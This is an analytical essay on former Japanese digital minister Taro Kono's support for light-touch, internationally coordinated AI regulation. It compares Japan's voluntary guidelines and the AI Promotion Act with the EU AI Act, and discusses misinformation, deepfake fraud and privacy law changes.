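# Taro Kono's case for light-touch, internationally coordinated AI regulation

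## Kono's office and the choice between law and guidance in 2023

Taro Kono, a Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) politician, was Japan's digital minister from 10 August 2022 to 1 October 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months into his term, and governments began to debate seriously how to regulate artificial intelligence. The European Union was already writing a law backed by fines. Japan, which held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, preferred to publish guidelines and rely on companies to follow them. Kono, who co-chaired the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Takasaki in April 2023, warned against basing policy on AI's dangers alone.

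Kono came to the job with long cabinet experience but no particular background in AI. He had been foreign minister from 2017 to 2019 and defence minister for the following year. His two terms as minister for administrative and regulatory reform, in 2015–16 and 2020–21, are more relevant to his later work. At the Digital Agency, founded in 2021 to run the state's digital reform, he pushed through changes to thousands of rules that stood in the way of digital tools.

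The reform programme began in November 2021, before Kono took office, and targeted about 5,000 rules that required paper documents, on-site inspections or a person stationed on the premises. Hiroki Habuka, a law professor at Kyoto University, described it in early 2023 in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls this regulation *for* AI, meaning legal reform that lets people use the technology, and distinguishes it from regulation *on* AI, which manages the risks. Kono had real power over the first but much less over the second.

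### Who ran AI policy

No single minister ran Japan's AI policy. In May 2023 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set up the AI Strategy Council, whose eight members came from universities, business and law and were led by Yutaka Matsuo, an engineer at the University of Tokyo. Ministers attended its meetings or sent statements to report on their own areas. The minutes of the first meeting, published under the council's Japanese name (AI戦略会議, 2023), give a fair picture of who was responsible for what.

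Sanae Takaichi, the science and technology minister and later prime minister, represented research interests and the security of sensitive technology. Communications minister Takeaki Matsumoto was responsible for the G7 talks on AI governance and a national laboratory's collection of Japanese language data. The industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, was funding computing power and supporting Japanese developers of large models. The education ministry oversaw schools, universities and, through its Agency for Cultural Affairs, copyright. Kono's statement gave his agency two tasks: getting ministries to use AI once they had examined its risks, and putting government data into a form that AI systems could use. The agency also worked on Data Free Flow with Trust, Japan's 2019 proposal for moving data across borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property.

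Kono sent that statement in writing. His parliamentary vice-minister, Masanao Ozaki, took his place at the first meeting and the fifth, in September 2023. Another vice-minister, Shin Tsuchida, did so at the ninth, in May 2024. The council met in person nine times during Kono's term. Takaichi attended every meeting, while the minutes show Kono only at the second, on 26 May 2023.

Attendance alone is weak evidence, since the industry and education ministers often sent deputies too. Who made the proposals and wrote the guidelines is better evidence. Takaichi suggested at the council's June 2023 meeting that the communications and industry ministries merge their separate AI guidelines, and those two ministries then did the drafting. The LDP also claimed some of the credit. In a December 2023 emergency proposal, 自由民主党's *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), the party's digital policy headquarters wrote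 that its April white paper had helped speed up the government's work, including the founding of the council.

Kono sat in the cabinet that adopted the national policy, he argued in public for part of its reasoning, and his agency applied it inside government, but it is a stretch to say he designed it. His clearest statement on the council's record came on 26 May. He told the members that disinformation and other risks needed a proper response, but that looking only at risks and becoming more timid than necessary would close off what AI could do. He wanted the government to assess the dangers and the possibilities with equal accuracy and to balance its measures accordingly. He did not choose between a statute and guidelines in either of his two statements to the council.

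### Law, guidance and risk

Binding rules, or hard law, are statutes and regulations that an authority can enforce with orders, fines or bans. Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that a government issues or endorses without legal penalties for ignoring them. Light-touch regulation relies on existing statutes and soft law, and adds new binding rules only where those are not enough.

Both laws and guidelines can be risk-based, meaning that their strictness depends on how much harm a given use of AI could do. Under this approach, a spam filter faces almost no requirements, while a tool that helps pick employees faces many. People sometimes use "risk-based" to mean the European approach, but Habuka describes Japan's approach as both risk-based and soft-law. In his CSIS paper, he compared the G7 countries' drafts and guidance and found that they had much the same content (transparency,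 impact assessments, record-keeping for risky systems) but differed in whether anyone could enforce it.

At the council's first meeting, one member said that debating whether to regulate by hard law was rather unproductive. The member argued that a sensible statute aimed at serious threats to human rights or democracy could help companies by making their obligations predictable, but that it was also naive to think a statute would settle everything.

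### The European law

In spring 2023 the EU AI Act was still a draft. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and the European Parliament had not yet voted on its own version. The proposal sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would ban a few uses outright, such as social scoring by public authorities, and impose a long list of duties on high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. People would have to be told when they encountered a chatbot or deepfake, and everything else would stay largely unregulated.

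The final text, which the EU adopted in May 2024, keeps that structure and adds rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser, explained how the law divides responsibilities to a Japanese audience in March 2025, at the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Webinar*. All developers of such models have transparency duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also manage that risk. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise the systems that companies build and sell for particular uses. Heikkilä argued that the law leaves plenty of room for innovation because it intervenes only where necessary.

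Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Negotiators raised the top fine from €30 million or 6% in the 2021 draft.

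### The Japanese guidelines

Japan started from its 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Some of the seven principles are protective, such as privacy, security and fairness, while others, such as education and innovation, encourage the use of AI. Habuka stresses in his CSIS paper that the government hoped to use AI to achieve dignity, inclusion and sustainability, and did not mean the principles as limits on the technology. In 2021 the industry ministry concluded that "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems are deemed unnecessary at the moment", with "horizontal" meaning rules that apply across every sector. It reasoned that detailed rules could not keep up with the technology and might stifle it.

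Japanese companies were already subject to laws that covered some uses of AI, though. Firms that trade securities at high speed by algorithm must register with the government, manage their risks and keep records. Large online malls and app stores must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings to the businesses that sell through them. Privacy law also applies to AI.

The government relied on guidance for the rest, and by 2023 it had issued rather too many sets. The communications ministry had published guidelines for AI developers in 2017 and for users in 2019, and the industry ministry had added a third set, on governance, in 2022. The two ministries merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business, published on 19 April 2024 after a month of public comment (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版） 概要*, 2024). The draft covers every organisation that handles AI in its business, including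 public bodies (総務省・経済産業省, *AI事業者ガイドライン案 概要*, 2023). It sets out common principles, then has separate parts for those who develop AI, those who provide it as a product or service, and those who use it at work. An annex adds sample risks, worked cases and a checklist. The aim, according to a background note from the prime minister's office, is to help businesses recognise the risks and take the necessary measures voluntarily (首相官邸, *事業者向けAIガイドライン（背景・経緯）*).

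### One hiring tool under both systems

Suppose a company in Tokyo builds software that reads and ranks job applications, and sells it to employers in Paris and Osaka.

The company is a "provider" under the AI Act for the Paris sale, wherever its offices are. Annex III of the Act lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Before the sale, the company must set up a process to find and reduce risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and make the system keep logs automatically. It must also test for accuracy and security, and design the product so that a person can understand and override the ranking. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The employer must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and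 tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them. In many cases, a rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the part the software played.

No outside inspector approves the ranking software before it goes on sale. The European system therefore leans on the company's own diligence more than its reputation suggests, and what distinguishes it is what can happen afterwards. A national authority can call for the documentation, order the company to fix the product and, if it does not, take it off the market. If the company is a large one with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. For a small firm turning over €10 million it is €300,000. (The EU originally set these duties to start in August 2026 and later postponed them.)

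In Osaka, the same product is covered by guidelines that are voluntary, and no authority checks whether they are followed. Under them, the company should read the common principles and the parts for developers and providers, work through the checklist, and tell its customer enough to use the ranking sensibly. The employer should follow the part for business users.

Some binding law does apply. The Act on the Protection of Personal Information governs what both firms do with applicants' data, and disobeying an order from the commission that enforces it is a criminal offence. The Employment Security Act restricts the personal data that an employer may collect from job-seekers. But a company can handle data properly and still sell a bad ranking. A council member made almost the same point at AI戦略会議 (2024), a joint session that August with a new study group on AI legislation, saying that inaccuracy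 and opacity in software that judges people go beyond what privacy law covers. Applicants ranked by software also have no equivalent of the rule on search rankings that protects shops ranked by an online mall.

An applicant who lost a job to a faulty ranking could still sue for negligence, but would have to show who had been negligent. Habuka's CSIS paper explains that this is hard because an AI system's output is unpredictable and its causes are difficult to trace. Japan's Product Liability Act lightens the burden of proof for victims, but it covers only tangible objects, so it might cover a defective robot but would not cover ranking software. The applicant may also never learn that they were ranked. The vendor probably worries more about public embarrassment than about a lawsuit. Habuka notes that Japanese companies have dropped AI projects after public criticism, mostly over privacy,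 though they had not necessarily broken any rule.

The vendor benefits because it can sell in Osaka this month and change the product next month without paying for a conformity file. Whether applicants are worse off depends on how many companies follow the guidelines voluntarily. A later history of Japanese policy, CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, suggests that large firms are fairly likely to comply, since they tend to accept government norms as part of the country's business culture. It suggests that small firms are less likely to, because guidelines often fail to reach them.

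Members of the August 2024 session also had doubts. One had often heard of AI being used to screen students applying for jobs, saw little evidence that its judgments were fair or its predictions correct, and worried about whether companies were following the law and the guidelines. Another had explained the guidelines to foreign companies and found that they moved on to other subjects once they heard there was no penalty. At the end of the public part of the session, Kishida raised the question of whether Japan needed a statute. The following year, parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which also has no penalties.

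## Why Kono wanted fast adoption, and whether guidance is enough

Kono wanted AI in wide use quickly, mainly because Japan was losing workers while its government still ran largely on paper. He thought software could do much of the paperwork. Whether these are also reasons to prefer guidelines to binding law is a separate question, and Kono said little about it. Most of the case for guidance comes from the government and the LDP.

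### A shrinking workforce and a paper state

"Robots are not a threat to the labour force in Japan," Kono told Bloomberg in May 2023, citing the country's shrinking population. The South China Morning Post carried the interview as *He's the guy pushing Japan to embrace AI*. In many countries, a machine that does a clerk's job may put the clerk out of work, but if the clerk is retiring and nobody has applied to replace her, the machine keeps the office open. Delaying its adoption then leaves the public without a service.

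内閣府's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides from July 2026, reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about 15 million, roughly a fifth, over thirty years. It also cites a Mizuho report's estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equal to about 12 million workers. That saving would offset most of the loss, which has already happened, but it is an estimate of what the technology might do.

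AI may also save labour in jobs that are not short of workers. Kono spoke of an acute shortage "in some industries", but his examples of what generative AI could do were office tasks. A care home gains no staff when a ministry summarises documents faster, and few clerks in their fifties will retrain as lorry drivers. The LDP conceded part of this in its May 2026 AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, where it called for retraining and a stronger safety net to deal with unemployment, wage swings and wider regional gaps. Kono's remark is therefore easier to defend for the labour force as a whole than for individual workers.

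Kono's account of why Japan had fallen behind is more original. Charlie Campbell interviewed him for Time that month. *Japan's Most Popular Politician Talks Modernization and Militarization* (Campbell, 2023) reports that Kono's ministry had found 9,000 regulations that still required old technology such as faxes, floppy disks and carved *hanko* stamps. (Habuka's count of about 5,000 dates from the start of the reform programme.) One clause required a photograph on colour film. Kono blamed a finance ministry that would not pay for upgrades, and said private companies had held back too, "because they have to be compatible with the government." On this view, outdated rules waste officials' time and also hold back the technology of everyone who deals with the state.

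Kono had seen the effects of paper-based administration during the pandemic, when he ran the vaccine rollout and the health ministry tried to count doses on paper. A grant of 100,000 yen per person took about six months to arrive because officials had to write to every household for its bank details. His agency had 800 staff, some part-time, for 125 million people, while Singapore had 3,500 for 5.5 million, about a hundred times as many per resident.

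This part of the argument is hard to fault, since AI is of little use where the law requires paper documents or in-person visits. But it concerns what Habuka calls regulation *for* AI, which means changing laws so that AI can be used. Someone could support repealing every rule that requires floppy disks and still want inspectors to check software that ranks job applicants.

### Generative AI in the ministries

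Kono was most specific about AI in a June 2023 interview with the Jiji news agency, published by Arab News Japan as *Generative AI use by govt staff has “big benefit”* (2023). He said an official could feed in a whole government white paper and get back a summary or a set of slides. AI might even draft ministers' statements to parliament, though he expected the drafts to be bland. Officials could then spend their time deciding how much further a minister should go. He thought the merits would "far outweigh" the demerits for central government staff, provided they handled data carefully.

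That was a forecast. The agriculture ministry had begun the first test in central government only in April, using ChatGPT to simplify online manuals for subsidy applicants and giving it only public information, according to The Decoder's *Japanese government tests ChatGPT for website updates* (2023). Four days after the Jiji interview appeared, the Digital Agency ran a workshop where officials tried to build their ideas on OpenAI's models. Naoya Osugi, who led it, was more guarded than his minister. In his slides, *ChatGPTを業務に組み込むためのハンズオン* (2023), he told the officials that nobody could know whether the morning's ideas had any value until they had tested them properly. He also quoted a former Microsoft executive's remark that only a third of the ideas tested at the company had improved what they were meant to improve. The workshop taught officials how to run a trial, but neither it nor the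 early reports from the agriculture ministry produced a figure for hours saved.

The government was also stricter with itself than with companies. Under a September 2023 agreement between ministries, officials could not enter confidential material into services that anyone can join by accepting standard terms. Under individually negotiated contracts they could use some of it, but only after a risk analysis and approval from the government's AI Strategy Team. The AI Strategy Council and its study group on legislation (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会) described these rules in their interim report, *中間とりまとめ*, in February 2025, four months after Kono left office. They wanted the state to lead by example in using AI, but urged caution wherever an output could seriously affect someone's rights. They cited Michigan, where a system for detecting benefit fraud had a 93% error rate over two years and falsely accused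 20,000 people. Kono's optimism about using AI for summaries and slides does not justify optimism about using it for decisions like these.

As of May 2026, the LDP said the government was still giving officials AI tools and had not yet redesigned their work.

### What Kono said about European rules

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in the country over possible breaches of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Kono took a question about the order at his press conference on 7 April. According to an automatically generated summary of the archived record, デジタル庁's *河野大臣記者会見(令和5年4月7日)* (2023), he commented on the ban in connection with GDPR compliance and said he planned to discuss AI at the coming G7 meeting. The summary does not show whether he approved of the order.

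The Japanese replies that newspapers quoted came from other officials. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Matsumoto, the communications minister, said the same day that he wanted the analysis to proceed "under an international framework". On 10 April the government's chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, said Japan was aware of what other countries were doing. He added that it would consider using ChatGPT in government once it had resolved concerns about privacy and security, according to a Reuters story reposted as *Japan Considers Government Adoption of ChatGPT-Like AI Technology, Wants Privacy Concerns Resolved* (2023).

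Italy's suspension of ChatGPT lasted four weeks. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *ChatGPT等に対する各国の個人情報保護当局の対応* shows that the regulator listed its demands on 12 April and lifted the suspension on 28 April, after OpenAI had made changes. Supporters of binding law can point out that a regulator with real powers got a product changed within a month, though opponents can reply that Italians lost the service in the meantime.

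Kono came closest to commenting on EU-style regulation when he discussed training data in the Jiji interview. He said Europe wanted restrictions out of concern for human rights and privacy, while Japan, the United States and Britain put development first and wanted restrictions only when needed. He was describing positions on that one topic. No direct comment by him on the AI Act, or on soft law as such, has turned up in his published interviews or in the AI Strategy Council's minutes. In April 2025, as an ordinary member of parliament, he gave a keynote on the Japan-EU digital partnership, which the Institute of Geoeconomics released as a video. His general outlook suggests that he was probably comfortable with his government's preference for guidelines.

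### The government's case for guidance

The government explains its own reasoning much more fully in the interim report. It accepts that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but argues that a law restricting people's rights has to define precisely what it covers, which takes time and makes the law slow to change. Guidelines can be updated as the technology changes. The ministries revised the AI Guidelines for Business seven months after publishing them, and again in March 2026, whereas the EU took three years to turn a proposal into a statute.

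A member of the AI Strategy Council had made a related point at its first meeting in May 2023, according to the minutes. The member said that Japanese law tries to define everything in detail, and so fails to regulate some things that it should while still regulating others that no longer need it. The member did not mention the floppy-disk clauses, but they are a good example, because they were sensible technical requirements when they were written into law and nobody took them out.

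The council and its study group also wrote that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them hold back research and services more than it required. This is plausible, but such cautious companies would also have the most to gain from the predictability that one council member expected from a sensible statute.

Japan also already has laws that apply to AI. The interim report lists fourteen risks from AI alongside the relevant statutes, and cites criminal cases in which people had used AI to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, write a computer virus and swindle money with an invented woman. The only risk with no statute listed is that people lose control of an AI as capable as a human in all areas. But some of the other entries offer little protection. For a person driven to suicide by conversations with an AI, the report lists the Basic Act on Suicide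 Prevention, which provides little remedy against the company. For biased hiring software, it lists many laws, from labour statutes to the civil code, but the applicant in Osaka would still struggle to use any of them.

The LDP put more weight on growth. In the March 2023 draft of its first AI white paper, the party's project team called the new models a possible trigger for economic growth. A year later, in its *AIホワイトペーパー2024 概要版* (2024), the party wanted Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country and favoured voluntary action, backed by soft law and the minimum necessary hard law. Japan was behind. Its private investment in AI came to about $0.7 billion in 2023, against $67.2 billion in the United States, according to the Cabinet Office's outline of the AI bill. Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act* adds a digital trade deficit of 6.6 trillion yen in 2024. Neither figure measures how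 much of the gap came from regulation, and Japan had no AI statute at the time.

### The case for binding rules, and the 2024 proposal

Heikkilä, the Commission adviser, argued for the European approach to his Japanese audience on the grounds of trust and a single legal landscape, according to the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation. Without a single law, a company selling across the EU would face up to 27 national laws, and complying with one strict law can cost less than complying with many loose ones. That argument is weaker in Japan, which has one legislature. The argument from rights applies better there, as the case of the rejected applicant in Osaka shows.

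Soft law also had critics in Japan. In *AI 規正論* (2023), Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, called for an end to what he saw as a habit of avoiding legislation. His plan kept voluntary compliance but added technical standards that companies would in practice have to meet and a system for certifying products against them, all backed by a statute and a committee.

The more surprising challenge came from inside the LDP. In February 2024 four lawyers and a professor, volunteers from the working group of the party's AI project team, circulated a draft on legal governance for responsible AI. They observed that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards legal controls on frontier models, the most powerful ones, and proposed a Japanese law imposing duties on their developers. This fitted the party's formula of minimum necessary hard law because it would cover only a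 handful of very large developers. In May the government's AI Strategy Team also considered rules for high-impact developers in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), and held that guardrails and innovation need not conflict.

By the following February the idea had been dropped. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka gives several reasons. Nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well, Donald Trump had repealed the American executive order on AI, and the LDP had lost its majority in October 2024, which made any ambitious bill hard to pass. The interim report adds that small models had become powerful too, so a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. Habuka thinks dropping the idea was reasonable, though he criticises the study group for deliberating in private. Three of the five drafters, Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, sat on the two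 bodies that wrote the interim report.

### What the AI Promotion Act lets the state do

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister, which draws up a national plan and issues guidelines. The state can collect information, investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. According to One Asia Lawyers (2026), only one of the 28 articles, Article 7, is really addressed to companies. It requires them to cooperate, but there is no penalty for refusing.

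So if applicants in Osaka complained about the ranking software, officials could ask the vendor how it worked, advise it to fix the fault and tell the public what they had found, but they could not order the software off the market. The Act also gives the applicants no claim they could take to court, because it creates no "enforceable rights or duties", according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's emerging framework for responsible AI*.

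The council and its study group had wanted a statute anyway because investigations depend on companies handing over information, and most of the generative AI used in Japan comes from abroad. They thought a legal duty would have some effect even without a fine. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Kyoko Yoshinaga defends the mix of soft and hard law as suited to Japan's legal culture and rejects the charge that it is "hands-off".

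By May 2026 the LDP had become less sure that guidance was enough. Its white paper that month admits that Japan has few effective tools for problems that existing laws don't cover, and asks the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for bad actors that ignore requests under Article 16, which covers investigations. It also argues that Japan can no longer wait for serious harm before legislating. One of its examples is Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. The penalties would apply to refusal to cooperate and not to the quality of the product, so they would be narrower than those in the AI Act. The paper also reopens the 2024 proposal, asking the government to keep studying whether developers of AI that society depends on should report on their safety arrangements. Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura were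 in its working group too.

### Light rules and low use

If light regulation encourages people to use AI, Japan should have been an early leader. The Cabinet Office's outline gave the following figures as reasons for the 2025 law. The usage figures come from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper, and the opinion figures come from a KPMG survey published in 2023.

| | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
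|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using generative AI | 9% | 35% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies using it at work | 47% | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 39% | 30% | 74% |
| Think AI needs regulation | 77% | 65% | 67% | 56% |

Germans were almost four times as likely as the Japanese to use generative AI, under the same privacy law that had let Italy suspend ChatGPT. Japan's lack of an AI statute was clearly not enough to make people use the technology. The table also cannot show that light rules reduced use, because the AI Act was not yet in force anywhere and the four countries differ in many other ways.

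The 13% is the most awkward figure for the Japanese approach because it was the lowest of the 17 countries in KPMG's survey. (The 77% falls in the middle of the 17, so it is less remarkable than the table makes it look.) The 13% suggests that rules might win over some people who stay away from AI. In another survey in the interim report, 620 people with no firm wish to use generative AI said what would change their minds. The most popular answers, at 22% each, were a way to monitor and audit its use, a way to tell fact from falsehood, and rules on privacy and leaks. But nearly four in five did not choose rules on privacy, and survey answers are a weak guide to what people will do.

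Other explanations have little to do with law. Shoji Watanabe, in *AIの現状と課題* (2025), blames unclear benefits, fear of malfunctions and a shortage of IT staff in the organisations that would use AI, since Japanese companies tend to contract out their software. Binding rules might reduce the fear of malfunctions but would not fix the staff shortage.

Newer evidence does not show much about whether the Promotion Act is working. In May 2026, when the Act had been fully in force for less than nine months, the LDP wrote that Japanese companies were still far behind those in other major countries in adopting AI, and that Japanese schools ranked 54th of 55 in an OECD comparison of AI use. It was too soon to call the Act a failure, but even a sudden rise in adoption would not prove that it had worked, because the Act barely changed what companies had to do and AI use was growing in many countries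 with quite different laws.

Europe is the obvious comparison, but the EU has postponed its most important duties, those on high-risk systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed moving their start from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. An article in *ARC WATCHING* (2026) attributes the proposal to pressure from technology companies and the US government, who said that strict rules would hold back innovation. In *AI 規正論 2.0*, Shimpo points to delays in the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The postponement is decent evidence that a detailed law is hard to put into practice, as the Japanese government had argued, but it doesn't show how such a law affects adoption, because nobody can measure how far a duty discourages companies before they have to obey it. A fair test would track the adoption of hiring or credit software in Europe and Japan for a few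 years before and after the new date.

Japan may get a better test by changing its own laws and rules. According to One Asia Lawyers, the cabinet's second AI Basic Plan, in July 2026, promised to keep the rules on AI, including the Promotion Act, under "active and constant" review. Two months earlier, the LDP had proposed that the Digital Agency set up a commission to review laws, guidelines and operating rules in every ministry and adapt them to AI that acts by itself. The proposal is a larger version of Kono's campaign against the fax machine. It could produce evidence that the national figures cannot, because each repeal has a date and applies to a known activity. If a ministry stopped requiring a person to inspect one type of site and operators there switched to AI, while operators of similar sites under the old rule did not, the repeal would be a likely cause.

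Such a result would support removing rules that block AI, but it would not show that guidelines are enough to manage the risks. The LDP's plan for the commission also covers liability and compensation for victims, so the review could add binding rules as well as remove them.

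## Misinformation, privacy and copyright

In the spring of 2023, Kono described two dangers of AI most clearly: false information and the mishandling of personal data. He traced both to the data that goes into a model. He left copyright to other ministers, and Japanese publishers and studios have since fought AI companies over it.

### False data and false answers

The G7 digital ministers ended their Takasaki meeting on 30 April 2023, and Kono posted his closing remarks on his website as *April 30th Press Conference*. He argued that generative AI that happens to draw on misinformation can produce fake news and other output that throws society into disorder. The Taipei Times quoted a blunter version, in which AI produces "fake news and disruptive solutions to the society" if the underlying data is fake.

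A language model learns from its training text which words are likely to follow others, and it has no separate list of true statements. If a rumour appears often enough in that text, the model will tend to repeat it, as fluently as anything else, to people who cannot see where it came from. Some of them will post the answer online, where the next model may train on it. Kono mentioned only the start and end of this process, false data and social disorder, but the steps in between are fairly uncontroversial.

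Kono's remedy was better-governed data, and he said generative AI had made Data Free Flow with Trust more important than ever. This approach suits privacy better than misinformation, since false claims can cross borders even when the data transfer follows every rule.

In a May 2023 interview, Kono recalled asking ChatGPT who Kono Taro was. It wrongly answered that he was the prime minister. "So you need to be careful," he said, according to the South China Morning Post. He added that data sets in languages other than English are small and "could be skewed", and that the government was talking with Microsoft and other companies about creating data sets.

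The point about small data sets is sound. If a model has trained on a thousand Japanese pages about a subject instead of a million, one lopsided source has much more influence. But thin or false data may not explain the wrong answer about Kono. Few web pages are likely to have called him prime minister. He ran for the LDP leadership in 2021 and lost to Kishida in a run-off, so the model may well have combined true statements into a false one. The communications ministry's 2024 white paper, *情報通信白書*, treats this fault, known as hallucination, separately from biased training data and states that developers cannot suppress it completely. Kono's advice to be careful still applies to such errors, but they fall outside his argument about fake data because a model trained on perfectly accurate data could still have given him the wrong job.

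### Deepfakes and the platforms

Kono's April argument also doesn't cover deliberate deepfakes. A fraudster can use a model trained only on genuine recordings to fake a celebrity's endorsement of a share, and better training data will make the fake more convincing.

Kono raised disinformation at the AI Strategy Council on 26 May but proposed no specific measure against it. According to the minutes of AI戦略会議, Takaichi said she had heard that in Taiwan the government, companies and experts could correct a fake story within two hours. One council member cited a recent fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which had pushed down share prices, but still opposed strong regulation because it would hamper legitimate activity and drive the abuse out of sight. Another doubted that anyone could enforce a duty to label AI content, because fakes are so hard to detect.

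In May 2026 an LDP team on deepfakes reported in *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言* that police had recorded 9,538 cases of investment fraud through social media in 2025, with losses of 127.5 billion yen. Both figures were up by about half in a year, and the average victim lost some 13.4 million yen. The figures cover all such fraud, with or without AI, but the team described fake advertisements in which Takaichi, by then prime minister, seemed to be promoting investments on the government's behalf.

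Since leaving office, Kono has been much tougher on platforms than he ever was on AI developers. In December 2024 he told the news site ABEMA TIMES that making platforms bear responsibility was very important, in a quotation preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2024). He was talking about slander and children's accounts, and did not mention false information. He wanted Japan to decide what platforms must not allow and then enforce those rules.

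Kono was due to discuss platform power with Ken Suzuki, co-founder of the news app SmartNews, in Tokyo in April 2026 (Tech for Impact Summit, *Taro Kono on Digital Governance*). The only record of what he said there seems to be an automatically generated summary of a press release, PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Taro Kono Urges One-Month Enactment of Anti-Ad Fraud Legislation* (2026). In that account, Kono proposed a fast-tracked law against fraudulent advertisements that the authorities could enforce within a month, while Suzuki recommended Taiwan's system, which makes platforms liable and requires them to remove such advertisements within 24 hours.

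If the summary is right, Kono wanted binding rules where the harm was clear and a known company could stop it. That is compatible with his 2023 warning against timidity about AI, though he does not appear to have connected the two.

The government has moved more slowly. According to the communications ministry (総務省), a law in force since April 2025 requires large platforms to respond faster to posts that infringe someone's rights and to be more open about how they respond. This helps celebrities when fraudsters use their faces, but does little about false stories that infringe nobody's rights.

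Kono had called for a law within weeks, but the plan the cabinet adopted in July 2026, *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画*, left legislation for later, if the damage called for it. Under the plan, the government would press platforms to verify advertisers' identities, disclose them to users and act on removal requests. On 7 August seven ministries and agencies, including the Digital Agency, which Kono used to head, sent the platforms a written request, according to the agency's *Implementation of a joint request from seven ministries and agencies* (2026).

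On 13 July 2026, parliament approved election rules that require labels on AI-generated images and videos and forbid users and platforms to spread false or distorted information about candidates. The rules take effect in March 2027 and carry no penalties. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) cites a suggestion by the business daily Nikkei that Japan wanted to avoid the kind of dispute the EU has had with the United States over fines. But some people make fake election news for money. The Business & Human Rights Centre (2026), summarising a Japan Times report from the February 2026 election campaign, notes that YouTube and TikTok reward accounts that attract many views. Without penalties, people who earn money from fake videos have little reason to label them.

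### Personal data without consent

Kono also warned on 30 April that mishandled data could lead to unintended breaches of privacy, and that AI might violate human rights as a result. That June, he recommended AI to the ministries on condition that "learning data is handled carefully", The Japan Times reported. He did not explain who would check how the data was handled, or what people could do if their data was mishandled.

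The Communist Party's newspaper, Akahata, had already argued that the state should do the checking. *Calls are growing in Japan for rulemaking on use of ChatGPT* (Japan Press Weekly, 2023) excerpts Akahata's 15 April editorial, in which the editors objected that nobody tells people how AI companies use the information they leave online. They thought Japan's privacy law existed mainly to put personal data to use, and they wanted the government to set strict legal limits on ChatGPT rather than leave the matter to OpenAI.

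In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data such as medical histories without consent, and told the company to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. The warning carried no fine and was much milder than Italy's order.

Three years later parliament relaxed the consent rule. The revised Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which the upper house passed on 10 July 2026, eases the use of personal data for AI development and adds safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). Hisashi Matsumoto, by then the digital minister, had defended the bill by warning that Japan could become an "AI colony". The fear is that a country unable to build its own AI will depend on systems and rules that others set, as Stanciuc (2026) explains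 in *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*. No comment by Kono on the bill has been found.

If a hospital in Osaka wanted to give patient records to a company building a diagnostic model, the old rule would normally have required each patient's consent. The new exception removes that requirement, provided that the company uses the records only for AI development or statistics. The hospital can leave the names on, as Akahata (2026) objected when the Communists voted against the bill. Names may help a developer match one patient's records from several hospitals, but they also make a leak much worse.

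The patient might learn of the deal from a website. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would require a web page naming both parties to each exempt transfer. A journalist or campaign group could search these pages for suspicious deals. Few patients will search them, and their records may already have been transferred by the time they find the relevant page.

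Katsuya Uga, a scholar of administrative law and former Supreme Court justice, still thought the bill a step forward in May, in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). Until then the commission could normally order a company to act only if the company had ignored a formal recommendation and serious harm was imminent. It had issued emergency orders once in twenty years. The revision lowers both thresholds. It also adds a surcharge, which Uga found too limited. Anadolu Ajansı (2026) reports a provision aimed at companies that misuse data on more than 1,000 people.

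He regretted that the bill left out collective lawsuits. This matters because a privacy claim is rarely worth bringing alone. After a huge leak of customer data in 2014 from Benesse, an education company, courts awarded individual customers a few thousand yen at most, less than many lawyers charge for a first meeting. The hospital's patient can sue in theory, but it would only be worthwhile if thousands of others joined her.

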